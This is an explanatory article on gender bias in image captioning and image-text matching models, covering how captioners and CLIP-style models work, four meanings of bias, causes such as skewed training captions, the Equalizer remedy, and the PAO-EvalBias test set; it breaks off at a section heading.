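# Gender bias in image captioning models: how FIBER and similar models tie professions and objects to men or women

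## What do captioning and matching models do, and what counts as gender bias in them?

Image captioning models write a sentence that describes a picture, and matching models score how well a given sentence fits a picture. Both learn from huge collections of pictures with text attached, and in the process they can learn which jobs and objects tend to appear with men and which with women. *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning* (Qiu, Dou and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a picture of a man who works as a nurse. CLIPScore, a common automatic metric for captions, gives a higher score to the incorrect caption "a woman who is a nurse" than to "a man who is a nurse". The word "nurse" seems the most likely cause, but with only one picture, the uniform, something in the background, or chance could also explain the result.

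To judge whether these models are gender-biased, it helps to know what they compute. It also helps to know which kind of bias someone means, because researchers have used the word for at least four different things.

### How a captioner writes a sentence

A captioning model, or captioner, builds its sentence one word (or piece of a word) at a time. At every step it computes a probability for each entry in its vocabulary, given the image and the words so far. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014), in *Show and Tell*, wrote this as a product, which in plain notation is:

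p(caption | image) = p(word 1 | image) × p(word 2 | image, word 1) × p(word 3 | image, words 1 and 2) × …

Training adjusts the network to make the human-written captions for the training images as probable as possible. It treats "man" and "woman" like any other words in the vocabulary, so anything in the image or in the sentence so far can raise or lower their probability.

To build a sentence from the probabilities, a captioning model can draw each word at random in proportion to its probability, take the most probable word each time, or run a beam search, which keeps the best few partial sentences at each step (Vinyals and colleagues kept 20). The choice of method can change how often captions mention men or women. Suppose that after "A" the probabilities are 0.48 for "man", 0.42 for "woman" and 0.10 for "person". Random drawing would give "woman" in about 42 captions out of 100, while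 taking the top word would give "man" in all 100, even though the two probabilities are close. The chosen word also becomes part of the input for every later word, so a caption that begins with "A woman" may go on to include stereotypes about women, as Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*.

Researchers can also examine a model's word probabilities directly instead of having it write a caption. In *VISOGENDER*, Hall, Abrantes and colleagues (2023) give a captioner a picture of a doctor and the opening "An image of a doctor and", then compare the probabilities of "her" and "his" as the next word.

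Chat models that accept images have since become commonly used to write captions. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) surveys this change. These models write longer and more detailed descriptions, but they still produce text piece by piece, so the formula still applies.

### How a matching model compares a picture with a text

A matching model scores how well a text fits an image instead of writing one. The best-known matching model is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. One of its two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length (512 numbers in a commonly used version). The matching score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space. It is 1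 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs, raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs, and lowers that of the more than a billion wrong pairings within the batch. Radford and colleagues began with a captioner-like model that predicted the exact words, but switched to learning which whole text belongs to which image because that took much less computing. As a result, CLIP gives a sentence a single score for how well it matches an image, with no separate scores for words such as "woman" and "nurse".

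A matching model can be used for image search with little extra work. A search service can compute the vectors for its whole collection once. When somebody types a query, the service computes a vector for the query and returns the images with the highest scores. The model can also choose between sentences for a single image, by scoring "a man who is a nurse" and "a woman who is a nurse" against it and taking the one with the higher score. FIBER, a vision-language model from 2022, can serve as a captioner or as a matching model, so it is convenient for comparing the two.

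### Two ways to grade a caption

Asking people to judge a captioning model's output is slow and expensive, so developers use automatic metrics. Two kinds of metric matter here.

An n-gram metric compares the runs of n words in a caption with those in reference captions written by people. For the male nurse, the reference might be "a photo of a man who is a nurse". The caption "a man who is a nurse" contains 18 runs of one to four words, and all 18 occur in the reference. If "woman" replaces "man", only 11 of the 18 match, because every run that includes the changed word no longer occurs in the reference. *CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) introduces an n-gram metric of the same name that gives less weight to runs found in the references of many images, on the assumption that they carry little information. The metric then computes the cosine between the caption's weighted counts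 and those of each reference, and averages the results.

CIDEr doesn't use the image when it scores a caption. It favours "man" for the nurse because a person wrote "man" in the reference. N-gram metrics like this mostly score gender correctly when the reference is correct, but references also reflect the habits of the people who write them. *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023) argues that such metrics probably reward captions for imitating how annotators describe each gender, for instance women "posing" where men are "standing".

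CLIPScore needs no references. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, put the words "A photo depicts" in front of the caption, take CLIP's cosine between that text and the image, replace any negative value with zero, and multiply by 2.5:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine, 0)

The 2.5 only makes the scores easier to read, since the cosines Hessel and colleagues saw ran from about zero to 0.4. For the male nurse, cosines of roughly 0.27 and 0.28 become 0.67 for the right caption and 0.71 for the wrong one. The metric is appealing because it agrees better with human graders. On one standard set of expert ratings, its rank correlation with the human grades was 51.2 (where 100 is perfect agreement), against 43.9 for CIDEr, which uses reference captions. Hessel and colleagues also warned that a score of this type reflects the biases of its pre-training data, and the nurse is an example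 of this.

### Four meanings of "bias"

Wang and colleagues criticize captioning research for using the term "bias" without defining it precisely enough. *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022) likewise reports that there is no standard measure, only several that measure different things. The examples below use small, invented numbers to show how these measures differ.

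A gender error is a caption that calls a person labeled "woman" a man, or the reverse. Neutral words such as "person" don't count as errors. If a captioner makes 2 errors on 100 images of men and 12 on 100 images of women, its accuracy is 98% for men and 88% for women, and the accuracy gap is 10 percentage points. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2020) reports that most of the captioners tested made many such errors, especially on women.

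A model can link a concept word (the job, activity or object word under test, such as "nurse" or "tie") to a gender even when its overall accuracy is the same for men and women. For example, a captioner might be given images of 100 male and 100 female nurses, and 100 male and 100 female mechanics. It calls 20 of the male nurses women and 20 of the female mechanics men, and gets everybody else right. That is 20 errors on 200 men and 20 on 200 women, so the overall accuracy gap is zero. But accuracy is 20 points higher for women among the nurses and 20 points higher for men among the mechanics, and averaging over jobs hides this. An overall gap can also exist without being tied to any particular job, as when a model makes 5 errors per 100 men and 15 per 100 women in every job.

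A person's gender can also affect which objects a captioner mentions, even if the captioner gets every "man" and "woman" right. Wang and colleagues compared images from COCO, a standard collection of photographs with five human captions each, in which annotators had recorded the same kind of object, controlling for the object's size and position. The captioner they used mentioned ties significantly less often when the person was labeled female, and dresses less often when the person was labeled male.

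Amplification compares a model's output with its training data. Suppose 60% of the people in the training captions about cooking are women, and the model then captions 100 new cooking pictures, of 60 women and 40 men. It writes "woman" for all 60 women, "man" for 20 of the men and "person" for the other 20. None of these captions gets a gender wrong, but 60 of the 80 that mention a gender mention a woman, so the share of women has risen from 60% to 75%. If the model instead called 10 of the women men and 10 of the men women, and labeled everyone else correctly, it would misdescribe 20 people but show no amplification, because 60% of its captions would still mention a woman.

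The usual formula does this subtraction for each word that leans towards a gender and averages the results. In 2022, Hirota and colleagues proposed a test that covers the whole caption. They blank out the gender words, train a classifier to predict the person's gender from what is left, and check whether it does better on the model's captions than on human ones. *Women also Snowboard* (Hendricks, Burns and colleagues, 2018) had introduced the Equalizer, a training method meant to make a captioner base its gender words on the person and not on the surroundings. The Equalizer lowered gender errors, but Hirota and colleagues found with their classifier test that it amplified bias in the rest of the caption. Reducing bias in one of these senses can therefore increase it in another.

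Skewed search results, finally, concern matching models and queries that mention no gender. Suppose a collection holds 50 male and 50 female doctors, and a matching model gives these scores:

| Image shows | "a man who is a doctor" | "a woman who is a doctor" | "a doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a man | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| a woman | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

A matching model can choose correctly between "man" and "woman" for every image and still rank 50 men above the first woman when someone searches for "a doctor". Accuracy does not measure this bias, because the query has no correct ranking of doctors. Detecting it requires comparing the share of men among the top results with their share in the collection.

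Hall and colleagues found this kind of split in real models. On pictures of two people at work, CLIP chose the correct pronoun more often for women than for men, by 27 percentage points. When the query was neutral ("the doctor and their patient") and the candidate images held equal numbers of each gender, CLIP on average returned more men than women in its top ten results, though this varied considerably between occupations. Someone who ran only the pronoun test might therefore conclude that CLIP leans towards women at work, the opposite of what the search test would suggest.

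### Who counts as a man or a woman

All of these measures need a gender label for each person pictured, and annotators, not the people pictured, supplied those labels, judging by appearance. Qiu and colleagues say that they classify gender expression, such as clothing, hair length, mannerisms and makeup, and that nobody can infer a person's identity or biological sex from appearance. Hall and colleagues speak of perceived gender presentation for the same reason. In these studies, "man" and "woman" therefore mean the gender an annotator perceived, and a "gender error" is a mismatch between the model's output and the annotator's label. Most labels will be right, but when one is wrong, the test penalises a correct caption.

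The gender labels have only two categories, so a non-binary person either gets a label that doesn't fit or is left out of the data. The caption templates used by Qiu and colleagues allow only "a man who is…" and "a woman who is…", and neither would be right for a non-binary person. Transgender and gender-diverse people are also scarce in such datasets, and Hall and colleagues expect models to do worse on them. Wang and colleagues consider their own use of binary labels a possible harm, since it may have erased or mislabelled some of the people depicted.

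To score well on a gender-error test, a model must be good at inferring gender from people's appearance. This seems to be a drawback of the method. Hall and colleagues acknowledge the problem and condemn using this ability for surveillance. A captioner that always wrote "a nurse" or "a person" would also make no gender errors, and it wouldn't need to infer gender.

### What harm a wrong word does

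A caption that calls a male nurse a "woman" causes representational harm, rather than the loss of a job or a loan. Wang and colleagues define this as harm that arises when a system shows some social groups in a worse light than others, and so affects what people believe about those groups. They use five types: denying people the chance to say who they are, presenting social categories as facts of nature, stereotyping, erasing, and demeaning. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives examples from image tagging, where a system attaches single words to a picture. A system that changes its gender tag when a person's appearance changes treats a social category as a visual fact, and one that gives different tags to standardised headshots of male and female politicians stereotypes them.

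The link with jobs is most direct in image search. Hall and colleagues argue that if a search for doctors mostly returns men, people who see the results associate gender with career success more strongly. A captioner that keeps calling doctors "he" similarly makes women less visible as doctors.

The application researchers mention most often, however, is describing images to blind and low-vision people. Vinyals and colleagues already gave it as a motive in 2014. If a caption calls a man "a woman", a sighted reader can see the mistake and ignore it, but a blind listener may have no way to check. Wang and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on this motive, because studies have found that captions like those in the standard training collections often don't give blind users the information they want. Wang and colleagues also found no proper names in either of the two collections they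 examined, so a captioner trained on them has had little chance to learn to name the people in a picture.

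## Why would a captioner write "man" because it sees a motorcycle?

Researchers have found three main reasons. First, the training captions mention men with motorcycles far more often than women with motorcycles. Second, "a man riding a motorcycle" is a stock phrase, and the part of the model that generates text can learn it while using little information from the image. Third, the rider may be small, blurred or under a helmet while the motorcycle is easy to recognise, so the model may choose the gender word based on the motorcycle. These causes are hard to separate because they all stem from the same captions, but they need different remedies.

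### Uneven captions, and models that make them more uneven

The best-known evidence on training data comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, who studied models that label images rather than write sentences. One of their models named the activity in a picture and the person doing it. For each activity or object they computed a simple share:

bias towards men = count(object, man) / (count(object, man) + count(object, woman))

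A man was the cook in 33% of the training images of cooking, but the trained model named a man as the cook in only 16% of new images from the same source. Where activities already leaned towards one gender, the model's predictions increased the skew by an average of 5.0 percentage points. For objects in COCO, the average increase was 3.6 points. The increases were larger, at 7.2 points for activities and 8.1 for objects, when at least 70% of the people in the training images were of one gender. In one extreme case, the share of men among people "serving" fell from 40% in the training images to 12% in the predictions.

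A model probably exaggerates the skew in its data because it has to choose one word per picture. Suppose half of the cooking pictures show clearly who is cooking and the other half give no usable clue. On the unclear half, the model makes the fewest mistakes by always writing "woman", which is right 67% of the time. It then mentions a woman in 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 100%, or about 83% of cases, close to the 84% that Zhao and colleagues observed. The split into halves is invented, but it shows that a model can amplify a skew by making as few mistakes as possible.

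They also tried leaving the trained model unchanged and adjusting its predictions for the whole test set together until the gender ratio for each activity was within 5 points of the training ratio. This cut amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. Hendricks and colleagues objected that the method needs all the test images at once and assumes they have the same mix of men and women as the training images. A captioner that describes one photograph at a time can't rely on either condition.

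Raw shares can overstate how strongly an object is tied to men. In COCO, 86.6% of the 66 object types that Zhao and colleagues examined leaned towards men, but Hirota and colleagues point out that the dataset has 2.25 times as many men as women. An object with no link to gender would therefore have a share of about 69% men.

In *Women Wearing Lipstick*, Sabir and Padró (2023) computed the same share for captions from seven captioners. It ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for motorcycles, 0.89 to 0.97 for skateboards and 0.47 to 0.58 for kitchens. About two thirds of the gendered captions in their test mentioned men, so a share of 0.5 for kitchens leans towards women. Sabir and Padró conclude that only some objects have a strong gender link. That seems right for motorcycles and skateboards, though comparing every object with 0.5 would miss the weaker links to women.

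### Annotators guess too

Part of the skew comes from the people who wrote the captions. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (Bhargava, 2019) describes a blurry COCO photograph of somebody doing a wheelie on a motorcycle. Nothing in the photograph reveals the rider's gender, but three of the five annotators wrote "a man", while the other two wrote "a person". A model trained on such captions learns to infer gender from the motorcycle, as those three annotators did.

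Some guesses are visible because annotators disagree. Bhargava found 615 training images in which every caption describes one person, but some captions use a male word and others a female one. In 77 of them, four annotators chose a female word and one chose a male word. In 47, the split was reversed, even though the collection has many more pictures of men. Bhargava infers that annotators mistake women for men more often than the reverse. The count misses pictures like the wheelie, where everyone who guessed made the same guess.

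### What Hendricks and colleagues measured

The 2018 study that introduced the Equalizer was an early attempt to measure this problem in captioners. COCO had no gender labels for its images, so Hendricks and colleagues took them from the captions. They labeled an image "man" if at least one of its five captions contained "man" and none contained "woman", and used the reverse rule for "woman". They discarded images whose captions contained both words.

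Under this rule, the wheelie photograph counts as a picture of a man, so a captioner that writes "man" because of the motorcycle is scored as correct. The error rates below therefore probably understate how often gender words depend on the surroundings.

They built a skewed test set, with roughly three images of men for every image of a woman, and a balanced one with 500 of each. Their baseline was the 2014 Show and Tell captioner, trained further on the skewed data. It made gender errors on 12.83% of the skewed set and 19.30% of the balanced one. It misidentified women as men in 34.11% of cases and men as women in 4.23%. Those two figures average about 19%, so the balanced set's larger share of women is enough to explain its higher error rate.

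The error rate was 0.303 for pictures with an umbrella, 0.277 for kitchens and 0.017 for ties. Ties may still influence the gender word despite their low error rate. They mostly appear with men in COCO, so a captioner that wrote "man" for every picture with a tie would almost always be right.

The baseline's errors on kitchen pictures also went against the stereotype. Its captions mentioned 0.59 women for every man, compared with 0.95 in human captions. The general bias towards "man" apparently outweighed any link between kitchens and women. For umbrellas, the link with women outweighed that bias. Among captions that mentioned a person with an umbrella, 64% of the baseline's used a female word, compared with 40% of the human ones.

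For motorcycles, the share of captions with a male word rose from 0.40 in the human captions to 0.81 in the baseline's. Unlike in Zhao's formula, the total here includes captions with neutral words such as "person". The baseline's gender error on motorcycle pictures was only 0.083, so most of the rise probably came from writing "man" where people had written "person" or "rider", which an error count misses, rather than from calling women men.

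### Does the gender word depend on the person?

A captioner can write the correct gender word based on something other than the person. To test for this, Hendricks and colleagues blanked out one small square of the image at a time and recorded how far the probability of "man" or "woman" fell. The square that caused the biggest drop mattered most for that word, and they checked whether it lay inside the outline of a person.

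The baseline's strongest spot fell on the person in 42.8% of cases, against 21.3% for a point chosen at random. So the person did matter, but in more than half of cases the strongest spot was somewhere else. A second method, which traces the word back through the network to the image regions that raised its probability, gave lower figures. When the strongest spot was on an object, umbrellas, benches and suitcases came up more often for "woman", and trucks, couches and pizzas for "man". The test uses only the strongest spot, so it doesn't show how much the person contributed when that spot was elsewhere.

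Bhargava tested the effect of the surroundings by removing them. Bhargava trained one model to write captions without gender words, and a separate classifier to label a cropped picture of the person as male, female or unclear. The classifier got 83.3% of the women right, against 66.3% for an ordinary captioner given the full image. For men, the two scored almost the same (85.6% against 85.5%). This fits the idea that the surroundings were leading the captioner to call women "man". But the classifier was also trained only for this task, so the crop may not explain the whole gain.

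More recent captioners also rely on the surroundings. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) found in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* that about 67% of the pixels that influenced the gender word from BLIP, a 2022 captioner, lay outside the person. The figure rose to about 75% when a box covered the person completely. Background usually takes up more of a photograph than people do, so the 67% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. The results with the person covered are stronger evidence, because BLIP still wrote gender words and the researchers' estimate of how much it exaggerated the link from object to gender more than tripled.

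### The Equalizer

The remedy that Hendricks and colleagues proposed adds two terms to the training loss, the number that training tries to make small. The first, the Appearance Confusion Loss, uses a copy of each image in which a flat patch of average colour covers the person. Wherever the human caption has "man" or "woman", it adds a penalty:

confusion penalty = | p("woman" | masked image) − p("man" | masked image) |

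The penalty is zero only if the two words are equally probable. A motorcycle with its rider hidden should therefore no longer favour "man".

The second term, the Confident Loss, uses the original image. For a picture of a woman it is:

confidence penalty = p("man" | image) / (p("woman" | image) + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and for a picture of a man the two words swap places. If the probabilities are 0.5 for "woman", 0.2 for "man" and 0.3 for "person", the penalty is 0.4. If they are 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90, it falls to 0.25. The penalty thus leaves the model free to write "person", as long as "woman" stays well ahead of "man". The full loss is:

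total = ordinary caption loss + 10 × Appearance Confusion Loss + Confident Loss

The table compares the Equalizer with the baseline and two simpler remedies. One repeats images of women in training until there are as many as there are of men. The other multiplies the ordinary loss by ten at every "man" or "woman". All figures are percentages, and the last four columns are for the skewed set.

| Training method | Error, skewed set | Error, balanced set | Women called men | Men called women | No gender word, women | No gender word, men |
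|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.83 | 19.30 | 34.11 | 4.23 | 19.61 | 20.72 |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 12.85 | 18.30 | 33.80 | 4.38 | 18.54 | 19.72 |
| Tenfold weight on gender words | 13.56 | 16.30 | 29.82 | 6.98 | 9.58 | 5.17 |
| Equalizer | 7.02 | 8.10 | 12.99 | 4.61 | 29.63 | 36.37 |

The Equalizer more than halved the errors on the balanced set, almost entirely by using the wrong gender word for fewer women. Most of that gain came from the Confident Loss, which alone brought the error down to 10.10%, compared with 13.90% for the Appearance Confusion Loss alone. The part of the image that mattered most to the word "man" also fell on a person more often, 51.1% of the time, up from 40.4%.

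The Equalizer used a correct male word in 59% of its captions of men, down from 75%, because it wrote neutral words more often. Its METEOR score, which compares captions with human references, fell from 25.2 to 24.3. It is debatable whether the neutral wording made the captions worse. When Hendricks and colleagues counted a picture as gendered only if at least three of the five annotators had used a gender word, the Equalizer matched the annotators better than the other models did. Some of its neutral captions were therefore for pictures that most annotators had also described without a gender word.

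The method did not remove the link either. With motorcycles, 65% of the Equalizer's captions still used a male word, compared with 40% of the human captions. When the people in the images were masked out, it still mentioned about two men for every woman, although its training loss had penalised that preference.

Nair and colleagues estimated the two directions of bias separately, which offers an explanation for the bias that Hirota and colleagues found in the rest of the Equalizer's captions. The Equalizer slightly reduced the influence of objects on gender words, from 27.4 to 25.5 on a scale where zero means as much bias as in the human captions. But it raised the influence of gender on objects from −43.7 to −8.9, which erased most of the model's earlier improvement on the human captions. A model that predicts "woman" with more confidence may also add more of the things captions usually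 say about women.

### Why equal numbers of men and women barely helped

The second row of the table is perhaps the most surprising. Showing the model as many women as men didn't change the error on the skewed set and lowered it by only one point on the balanced set. If the problem were that COCO has too many men, this should have fixed it.

Hendricks and colleagues suggest that equalising the total numbers of men and women left the combinations of gender with object or setting unequal. In an invented collection of 300 images of men and 100 of women, 90 of the men and 10 of the women are on motorcycles, while 50 men and 50 women are in kitchens. Using each image of a woman three times makes the totals equal and weakens the link between men and motorcycles. But the motorcycle images still show 90 men and 30 women, so "man" remains the better guess by three to one. The repetition also creates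 a link between women and kitchens, because the kitchen images now show 150 women and 50 men.

One could balance every object separately, but a photograph contains many objects, along with a place, clothes and a pose. Hendricks and colleagues consider it infeasible to balance all the combinations.

### Habits of wording

The language part of a captioner also tends to repeat phrases that are common in its training captions. Bhargava found that 433 of the 2,658 training captions containing "a man in a" continue with "suit". A captioner trained on COCO wrote "a man in a suit and tie" for pictures in which nobody wore either. About half of the training captions that mention one man and one woman join them in a phrase like "a man and a woman", compared with 89 out of 95 of the model's captions.

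In these examples the gender word comes first and influences the words after it. With beam search, a later phrase such as "riding a motorcycle" can also affect the choice of "man", because the search compares whole sentences. Suppose "woman" has a probability of 0.42 and "man" 0.40, and "riding a motorcycle" follows with probability 0.3 after "woman" and 0.5 after "man". The full captions have probabilities of 0.126 and 0.200, so the search returns the caption with "man", even though "woman" was slightly more probable on its own.

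Hirota and colleagues tried to measure how much of the bias comes from language by masking parts of the images. They ran their classifier test on the resulting captions and averaged the classifier's confidence, counting wrong predictions as zero. A classifier that is only guessing has 50% confidence and is right half the time, so unbiased captions score 25. They tested SAT, an older captioner, and OSCAR, a newer one.

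| Image given to the captioner | SAT | OSCAR |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| Most gender-linked object masked | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| Person masked | 39.1 | 39.7 |
| Both masked | 37.2 | 39.0 |

The scores stayed far above 25 even when both the person and the object were masked. Hirota and colleagues conclude that the language model produces a large part of the bias, but this seems too strong. Masking one object leaves the rest of the scene visible, so a baseball field is still recognizable without the player and bat. The human captions also scored about 39 on the same test, so the captions of masked images revealed gender about as much as ordinary human captions do. Some of the remaining gender signal may reflect differences in what men and women are doing in the photographs.

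The same work warns against judging newer models by gender errors alone. The gender error rate fell from 14.3% for the oldest captioner tested to 1.4% for OSCAR, while bias amplification in the rest of the caption rose from 3.7 to 9.2 points. The amplification figures depend somewhat on the classifier. When it used a different text encoder, the oldest model showed no amplification.

### Image or text?

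A cleaner way to separate the sources is to change one input and hold the other fixed. Srinivasan and Bisk (2021), in *Worst of Both Worlds*, did this with VL-BERT, a model that fills in a blanked-out word in a caption using both the sentence and the image. Their score compares the probability of an object word when a gender is given with its probability in a neutral case:

association(purse, woman) = ln [ p("purse" | woman) / p("purse" | neutral) ]

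The researchers measured the effect of the text by keeping the image the same and changing "person" to "man" or "woman" in the sentence. They measured the effect of the image by using "person" in the sentence and showing pictures of men or of women, with no image as the neutral case. They also compared VL-BERT with BERT, a text-only model, to measure what training on image-text pairs had added.

Both the sentence and the picture affected the model's predictions. "Purse" became more probable when the sentence contained "woman" or the picture showed one, while pictures of men raised the probability of "briefcase" and "beer" more than pictures of women did. For "suit" and "wine", the gender in either input made little difference. In some cases the stereotype overrode the picture, and the model gave another word a higher probability than the object shown. This detailed comparison covers only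 six objects with 12 images each, so the individual results are fragile. A wider text-only comparison of 40 stereotyped objects found that training on images and captions had shifted most of them towards men relative to BERT.

Later studies reached different conclusions about where in the network the bias is. *Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024) changed the internal signals of a vision-language model one component at a time and found that the image part contributed more to gender bias than the text part. However, the text in that experiment was only a list of object categories, so patterns in language had little chance to affect the result.

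*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) ran a similar test on newer chat models that accept images, and the results differed by model. In LLaVA-1.5, the influence of the language layers grew with depth, while that of the vision layers stayed flat. The vision layers accounted for 44–48% of the effect in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, compared with roughly 30% in LLaVA-1.5. In InstructBLIP, the vision layers contributed almost nothing when the question named an occupation, but dominated when it didn't. There may be no general answer to whether the bias comes from the image or the text.

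Models also seem to have a general bias towards "man" that doesn't depend on any one object. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four chat models on pictures of faceless workers, making them choose between male and female. The models chose "male" for 88–97% of the hairdressers, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. If the job alone had decided the word, the answer should have been "female". Inside the models, associations with women peaked in the middle layers and weakened towards the output, while associations with men kept growing. This suggests that a model can learn the link between hairdressing and women and still produce "male".

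### Tracing the link back to web-scale data

COCO has about 120,000 images, with captions that people wrote for the dataset. Newer models learn from hundreds of millions of images paired with the text that surrounded them on the web, and until recently nobody had counted the men and women in such a collection. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) counted them in a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs that others have used to train versions of CLIP. Automatic tools found about 200 million people who appeared large enough in the images to label. Roughly 42% were labeled as men and 35% as women, and the rest were unclear or in boxes that contained people of more than one gender.

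The audit then tested whether these counts predict what a model learns. For each of 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", Girrbach and colleagues took the captions containing the word and computed the share of women among images that showed only women or only men. They compared this share with the word's association in a CLIP model trained on the same collection:

association = (average cosine with images of women − average cosine with images of men) / standard deviation of all the cosines

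A straight line through the data explained between 57% and 71% of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on which photographs represented men and women. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, the figure was about 64%.

This is the most direct evidence so far that counts of who appears with which word carry over into a model. It is still a correlation, because the audit did not change the counts and retrain CLIP from scratch to test whether they cause the associations. The gender labels also came from a classifier that sometimes used clothing when most of the person was out of view, so a little of the bias under study may have entered the measurement. Roughly a third of the variation remains unexplained. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that some of it comes from indirect links, in which a word that rarely appears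 with people picks up a gender from words that often appear beside it.

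## How is a profession or object word tested for a link to one gender?

An overall accuracy gap can hide links between individual words and a gender, so researchers compare a model's accuracy on men and women separately for each word. Qiu and colleagues built an image set, PAO-EvalBias (short for professions, activities and objects), to do this for 179 words.

### Building the image set

The set covers 88 professions, 52 activities and 39 objects, although the published table of image counts has 90 professions, including both "police officer" and "police". Qiu and colleagues took the words from three earlier studies, two of which tested models that generate images from text. For one of those two, *How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, Bansal, Yin and colleagues (2022) had models generate pictures of people in various jobs, or wearing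 things such as suits, scarves and makeup, and counted the men and women in the results. The activities probably come from *Counterfactually Measuring and Eliminating Social Bias in Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Wang and Sang, 2022), which also has 52.

A few of the "objects" are odd, so a result for one of them would be hard to interpret. "Healthy" is an adjective, yet it has 239 pictures of women and 212 of men, and the caption template turns it into "a woman with a healthy". "Aviator" could mean a pilot or a pair of sunglasses, and "punch" could mean a drink or a blow.

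For each word, Qiu and colleagues wrote one caption per gender from a template, such as "a woman who is a dentist", "a man who is cooking" or "a man with a cat". They searched Bing, Google Image Search and the photo site Pexels with these captions and retrieved 250 images for each word and gender. They then added photographs from VL-Bias, Zhang and colleagues' image set, mainly for the activities, and from COCO for the objects.

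Annotators removed duplicates and any picture that didn't match its caption. Two of them first judged the same 100 randomly chosen pictures, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.917. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both annotators kept about half of the 100 pictures, they would agree on 50% by chance, and a kappa of 0.917 would mean that they agreed on about 96. After that, only one annotator checked each picture. Human checking was still a sensible choice, because using CLIP as the filter could have put some of the bias under test into the labels. When Bansal and colleagues used CLIP to classify the gender of people in generated images, its labels matched those of human annotators only 78–85% of the time.

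High agreement doesn't guarantee that the profession labels are right. The set has 106 women and 177 men labeled "lexicographers", and it isn't obvious how anyone could tell a lexicographer from an editor in a photograph.

The finished set has 92,049 images. Each image has a correct caption ("a woman who is a dentist"), an incorrect one ("a man who is a dentist") and a reference caption ("a photo of a woman who is a dentist") for the metrics that need one.

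### From captions to "man-biased" and "woman-biased"

For each word and gender, Qiu and colleagues compute the share of images on which the right caption gets the higher score:

accuracy(gender, word) = number of images where score(right caption) > score(wrong caption) / number of images

A tie counts as a mistake. N-gram metrics pass this test every time, because the reference always contains the right gender word.

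For other models, the accuracies for men and women will rarely be exactly equal, even if the word has no link to gender, because each group of pictures is only a sample. The study therefore counts a gap only if it is statistically significant (p < 0.05) in a bootstrap test, which simulates collecting the pictures again. If there are results for 200 women, for example, a computer draws 200 results at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same for the men, computes the gap, and repeats the procedure many times. If nearly all the gaps fall on the same side of zero, the original gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

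In *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025) resampled images within each gender in this way to test a matching model on 220 face photographs and 150 phrases about jobs and activities. They also swapped the gender labels to estimate how large the associations would look if gender made no difference. This check is useful because even random data produce some associations.

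In PAO-EvalBias, a word is "woman-biased" if accuracy is significantly higher on women, and "man-biased" if it is significantly higher on men. These names can mislead, because the model misdescribes men more often when a word is woman-biased. Each of the 179 words is tested separately at the 5% level, so about nine would be labeled by chance even if none had a real gap.

### Uneven numbers of pictures

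Most words have roughly 200 pictures of each gender, but there are large exceptions. The last column below gives a rough estimate of how big a gap must be to count as significant, assuming the model is right about 80% of the time for both genders.

| Word | Pictures of women | Pictures of men | Gap needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| standing | 1,230 | 2,558 | 3 |
| teacher | 232 | 226 | 7 |
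| mechanic | 40 | 620 | 13 |
| porter | 6 | 188 | 33 |

The study computes accuracy separately for each gender, so having more men than women doesn't by itself shift the gap, but it does affect which words get a label. A gap of 5 points would make "standing" biased and leave "teacher" neutral.

With only six pictures, the bootstrap can also make a result look far more certain than it is. Suppose a model gets all six female porters right and 180 of the 188 male ones. Every resample of the women will show 100% accuracy, since there are no mistakes to draw, and almost every resample of the men will show less. The test would classify "porter" as woman-biased from six photographs, even though a model that is right about 90% of the time would get all six right more than half the time.

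Qiu and colleagues defend the uneven counts by arguing that the mix of men and women varies between jobs, and that forcing a balance could distort the data. Their argument isn't very convincing, because the counts don't match the real world either. The set has 217 female truckers and 119 male ones. The numbers seem to depend mostly on what the search engines returned, what the annotators kept and which other collections had pictures to add. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* avoids the problem by using a balanced sample of 500 for each model and image collection.

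As a check, the PAO-EvalBias study repeated its CLIPScore analysis without 15 of the words that had uneven counts of women and men, including "mechanic" and "porter". The share of words with a significant gap fell from 55% to 51%, but part of this small fall may come from an error in the total. The new figure for activities, 53.85%, equals 28 out of 52, so the total still seems to include the four activities that were supposed to be removed. Without them, the figure would be 28 out of 48, or 58%. The check also kept "footballer" (133 women, 522 men) and "police" (151 women, 984 men), which are more uneven than some of the words it dropped. The uneven counts probably don't explain the overall result, but they make the labels of individual words less reliable.

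### What the accuracy gap measures

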